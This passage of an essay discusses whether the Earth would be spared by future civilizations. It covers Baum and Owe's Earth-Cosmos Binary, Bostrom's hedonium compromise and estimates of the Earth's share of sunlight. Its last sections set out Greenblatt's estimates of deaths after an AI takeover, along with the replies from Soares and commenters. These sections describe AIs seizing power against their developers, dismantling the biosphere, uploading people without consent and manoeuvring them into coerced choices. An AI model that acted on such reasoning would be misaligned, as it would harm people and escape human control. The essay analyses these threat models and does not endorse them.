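Even without people, the Earth wouldn't be safe forever, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the planet too hot for most life in about a billion years. Jebari and Sandberg argue in *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* (2022) that human technology could prolong the biosphere's life, perhaps by several billion years. They are partly answering the few ecocentrists who would welcome the permanent collapse of industrial civilization. They argue that even someone who gives no weight to human interests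 has a strong moral reason to preserve that civilization for as long as the biosphere needs it.

This argument doesn't require the civilization's members to have bodies. Uploads could use robots to maintain a giant sunshade, if they still cared about a world they had left. The biosphere would then rely on whoever maintained the shade, so it would lose some of the independence that Holt wants for it. But it would still contain living herons, and it could run by itself for a very long time before it needed the shade.

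### Keeping the Earth and transforming the rest

A civilization that can simulate the whole Earth can probably get the materials it needs from somewhere other than Earth. Baum and Owe ask what people should do with the cosmos if they gain that sort of power. They imagine a genie that will grant one wish and can rearrange matter in any way physics allows, but can't reason about morality, so people have to tell it what to aim for. It could, for example, turn a planet into a giant mind full of pleasure. They call such changes "radical optimization", which means altering something in an extreme way to make it as good as possible by a chosen standard.

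Their answer is the Earth-Cosmos Binary, set out in a 2022 preprint, a version of which appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2026. Humanity would preserve the Earth and some region around it for the life already here, and radically optimize the rest of the cosmos within reach. They leave open where the boundary should be, what should happen inside it and what the genie should produce outside it.

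Under this arrangement, people who want to stay would keep the original Earth, which is better for them than any simulation. Those who prefer to leave could have simulated Earths, run on computers built with material from other planets.

The main argument for the binary is that it gives each side nearly everything it wants. Our galaxy contains between a hundred billion and a trillion stars, and estimates of the number of galaxies fall in the same range. Only part of the universe is accessible, but the optimizers could give up the solar system, or even the whole Milky Way, and still have almost everything they could reach.

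The binary is also a hedge. If the genie misunderstands its instructions and fills the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, the Earth will still have its present value. The binary might also prevent a war. People who feared that advanced technology would replace them might fight to stop others from building it, in a world that still has thousands of nuclear weapons. They would have less reason to fight if everyone had agreed to leave the Earth alone.

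Bostrom considered a similar compromise in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked what we should want if morality required turning everything, including us, into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He suggested converting nearly all of the accessible universe and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves. He was inclined to prefer this, and admitted that preferring it means not giving morality absolute priority.

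That admission leads to the strongest argument against both compromises. If it is good to turn a dead planet into something wonderful, the same reasoning applies to a living planet whenever the result would be better than what is already there. The planet-sized computer that Bostrom cites could run about 10²⁶ human brains. If the Earth could supply the material, keeping the Earth as it is would mean giving up ten million billion possible people for each of the ten billion in the earlier estimate. That is a very large number of lives, even if it may be a tiny fraction of what the cosmos could hold.

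Cohen's principle doesn't help much here, because it allows replacement when the gain is large enough. People who want to stay need to argue instead that nobody may kill existing people to make room for happier new ones. Most of us accept this in ordinary cases. For example, a council may not kill an elderly widower because a family of six would benefit more from his house.

The reply is a stronger argument for sparing people than for sparing other life, such as moss. The case for sparing the rest of the biosphere has to rely more on the value of what already exists and on doubt about whether the critic's theory is right. Baum and Owe have some sympathy for optimizing everything. They find the case for the binary compelling but accept that they can't definitively reject the alternative.

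Other critics would leave the whole cosmos alone, because natural processes may have value even on lifeless planets. Baum and Owe doubt that this value outweighs the value of what people could create there, though one variant of their proposal would preserve other inhabited worlds as well as the Earth. They also consider letting optimized beings live among us, but reply that beings who enjoyed keeping people as pets might enjoy the Earth even more as a wildlife preserve.

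A more technical objection is that the future may contain infinite value. If adding anything to infinity leaves it unchanged, the fate of the Earth makes no difference to the total, so the total gives no reason either to keep the Earth or to destroy it.

### The Earth's share of the sunlight

Within the solar system, the cost of sparing the Earth is easy to estimate. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*², where *d* is our distance from the Sun. The Earth blocks a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is its radius. The share it intercepts is

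π*R*² / 4π*d*² = ¼ × (6,371 km / 149,600,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. A civilization that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap for the Earth would give up, in a whole year, the energy that the Sun emits in about a seventieth of a second. The engineers would also have to direct the collectors' waste heat away from us.

A faithful simulation might not save much of this energy. The sunlight falling on the Earth comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Simulating every microbe took 10³⁶ operations a second on the earlier estimate. If each operation erased just one bit at the theoretical minimum for room temperature, the simulation would need 2.9 × 10¹⁵ watts, or about a sixtieth of the sunlight. If each operation erased more than about 60 bits, it would need more energy than the physical Earth receives. (A colder computer would do better, but existing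 computers do vastly worse.)

Simulating only the ten billion human brains would take about 290 kilowatts on the same assumptions, roughly the power of a fast car's engine.

Sparing the Earth would take few resources, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, argued in 2024 that a superintelligent AI wouldn't leave the Earth its sunlight merely because there was plenty more. He compared the Earth's share of the Sun's light to about 77 dollars out of a fortune of 170 billion, and pointed out that a billionaire won't give you 77 dollars just because he can easily afford it.

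### What an AI in power might keep

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks the small amount of resources needed could matter a great deal. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt (2025) asks how many people would die if AIs acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power.

*But why would the AI kill us?*, an earlier post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, argues that an AI truly indifferent to sentient life would destroy all such life on Earth. Greenblatt agrees that if the AIs had no motive to keep people alive, people would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. The AIs might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials. But a very slight motive might be enough to save people, whether it came from the AIs' own preferences or from trade with others who cared about people,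 such as aliens.

| What the AIs keep | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost | What people who want to stay would have |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth, without catastrophic damage | Probably less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources | The biosphere, but no power over its future |
| People in shelters | Less than keeping the Earth, with a delay of probably under a month | Their bodies and each other |
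| People as uploads | Perhaps a trillionth, or less | Whatever the AIs chose to simulate, if uploads are conscious and survive |

Sparing the Earth would set the AIs back mainly by delaying their expansion, because distant galaxies keep moving out of reach while they wait. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt says the delay would probably be less than a year. Uploading people would also take time, since the AIs would have to gather and scan them before they died, so uploading them instead of sparing the Earth may save less time than it seems.

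Keeping people in shelters or computers would take fewer resources than preserving the biosphere, so AIs that cared only slightly about human beings might do that and destroy everything else, even if people wanted to stay. Caring about other animals could help the biosphere, but one commenter points out that it could also make protecting people seem to require more resources, because the AIs would have to protect whales and chimpanzees as well.

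Greenblatt guesses that about half the people now alive would die after an AI takeover and puts the chance of extinction at roughly 25 percent, but describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. The deaths include people the AIs upload without consent, unless those people would be fine with it on reflection. In the discussion, Greenblatt also counts an upload as dead if the AIs pause it and never restart it.

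The exception for people who would accept uploading on reflection is risky. One commenter thinks an AI could reasonably claim to know better than we do what we will want after a month's thought. Malette's doctor could have said something similar. Another commenter expects many religious people to find uploading more frightening than death. Greenblatt replies to the first commenter that it would be natural for an AI to avoid uploading people who regard it as death, unless there were no better option, since keeping them physically alive takes only slightly more resources.

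Soares was unconvinced by the post. In a reply that someone copied into the discussion, he agrees that a rogue superintelligence would at best reduce humanity to something like zoo animals. He expects that any weak preferences it had about humans would probably be distorted, and that existing people wouldn't be the best way to satisfy them. He also doubts that an AI is likely to store people and sell them to aliens, and thinks most ways of doing so would involve a step that most people would call death.

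A distorted preference could produce a very poor simulation. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's site puts the chance that an AI would care about humans even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader expects that any concern that did survive would produce low-fidelity simulated humans who praised the AI all day. In the other discussion, someone compares such a substitute to a plush toy that satisfies a wish for a pet. The simulation would then need only enough fidelity to satisfy the AI, and might contain nobody who could notice what was missing.

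A different commenter argues that physical people would use too much matter. The commenter assumes that a kilogram of the best possible computer could perform at least 10³⁵ operations a second, and that a comfortable human life requires 100 times a person's weight in matter. An 80-kilogram person would therefore need 8,000 kilograms, which could otherwise perform nearly 10³⁹ operations a second. The commenter estimates that all existing computers would take about three billion years to perform that many operations, and concludes that humans could survive a takeover only as uploads.

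The comparison assumes an extraordinarily powerful computer. If Bostrom's planet-sized computer had the mass of the Earth, each kilogram would perform only about 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, 8,000 kilograms could run around 100,000 uploads, so the comparison would still strongly favour uploads.

Greenblatt replies that the AIs would lose far more from the initial delay than from giving humanity an entire star in the long run. Greenblatt also asks whether humans would destroy aliens who wanted to keep their planet, just to get a little more computing power. One reader who finds the argument about computation tempting notices that it also applies to humans. On reflection, people might conclude that the best universe contained no biological humans, an idea the reader calls "kind of heretical".

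The disagreement is partly about what caring slightly means. One commenter values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents, and so buys only peaches rather than spending one percent of the budget on apples. An AI that slightly valued a living Earth might likewise choose another galaxy over it every time. Greenblatt instead means a willingness to give up a billionth of what one has, however rich one becomes. In the discussion, Greenblatt estimates a chance of about 35 percent that AIs would care about us for our own sake, defined as being willing to use at least a ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive.

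*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests another possible motive. A superintelligence might leave some things a degree of autonomy because they already exist, even if it could create better ones. This is much like Cohen's attitude to statues, and people who want to stay would be lucky if an AI shared it.

An AI might also obtain people's consent by leaving them with bad alternatives. One commenter imagines it manoeuvring people into a choice between death, a modest physical life and a vastly richer life as an upload. The commenter thinks most people would choose uploading on reflection, but calls this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". If Greenblatt's estimates are right, the AI could have left the Earth alone by giving up less than a billionth of its resources, so it would have coerced the people who agreed to be uploaded.
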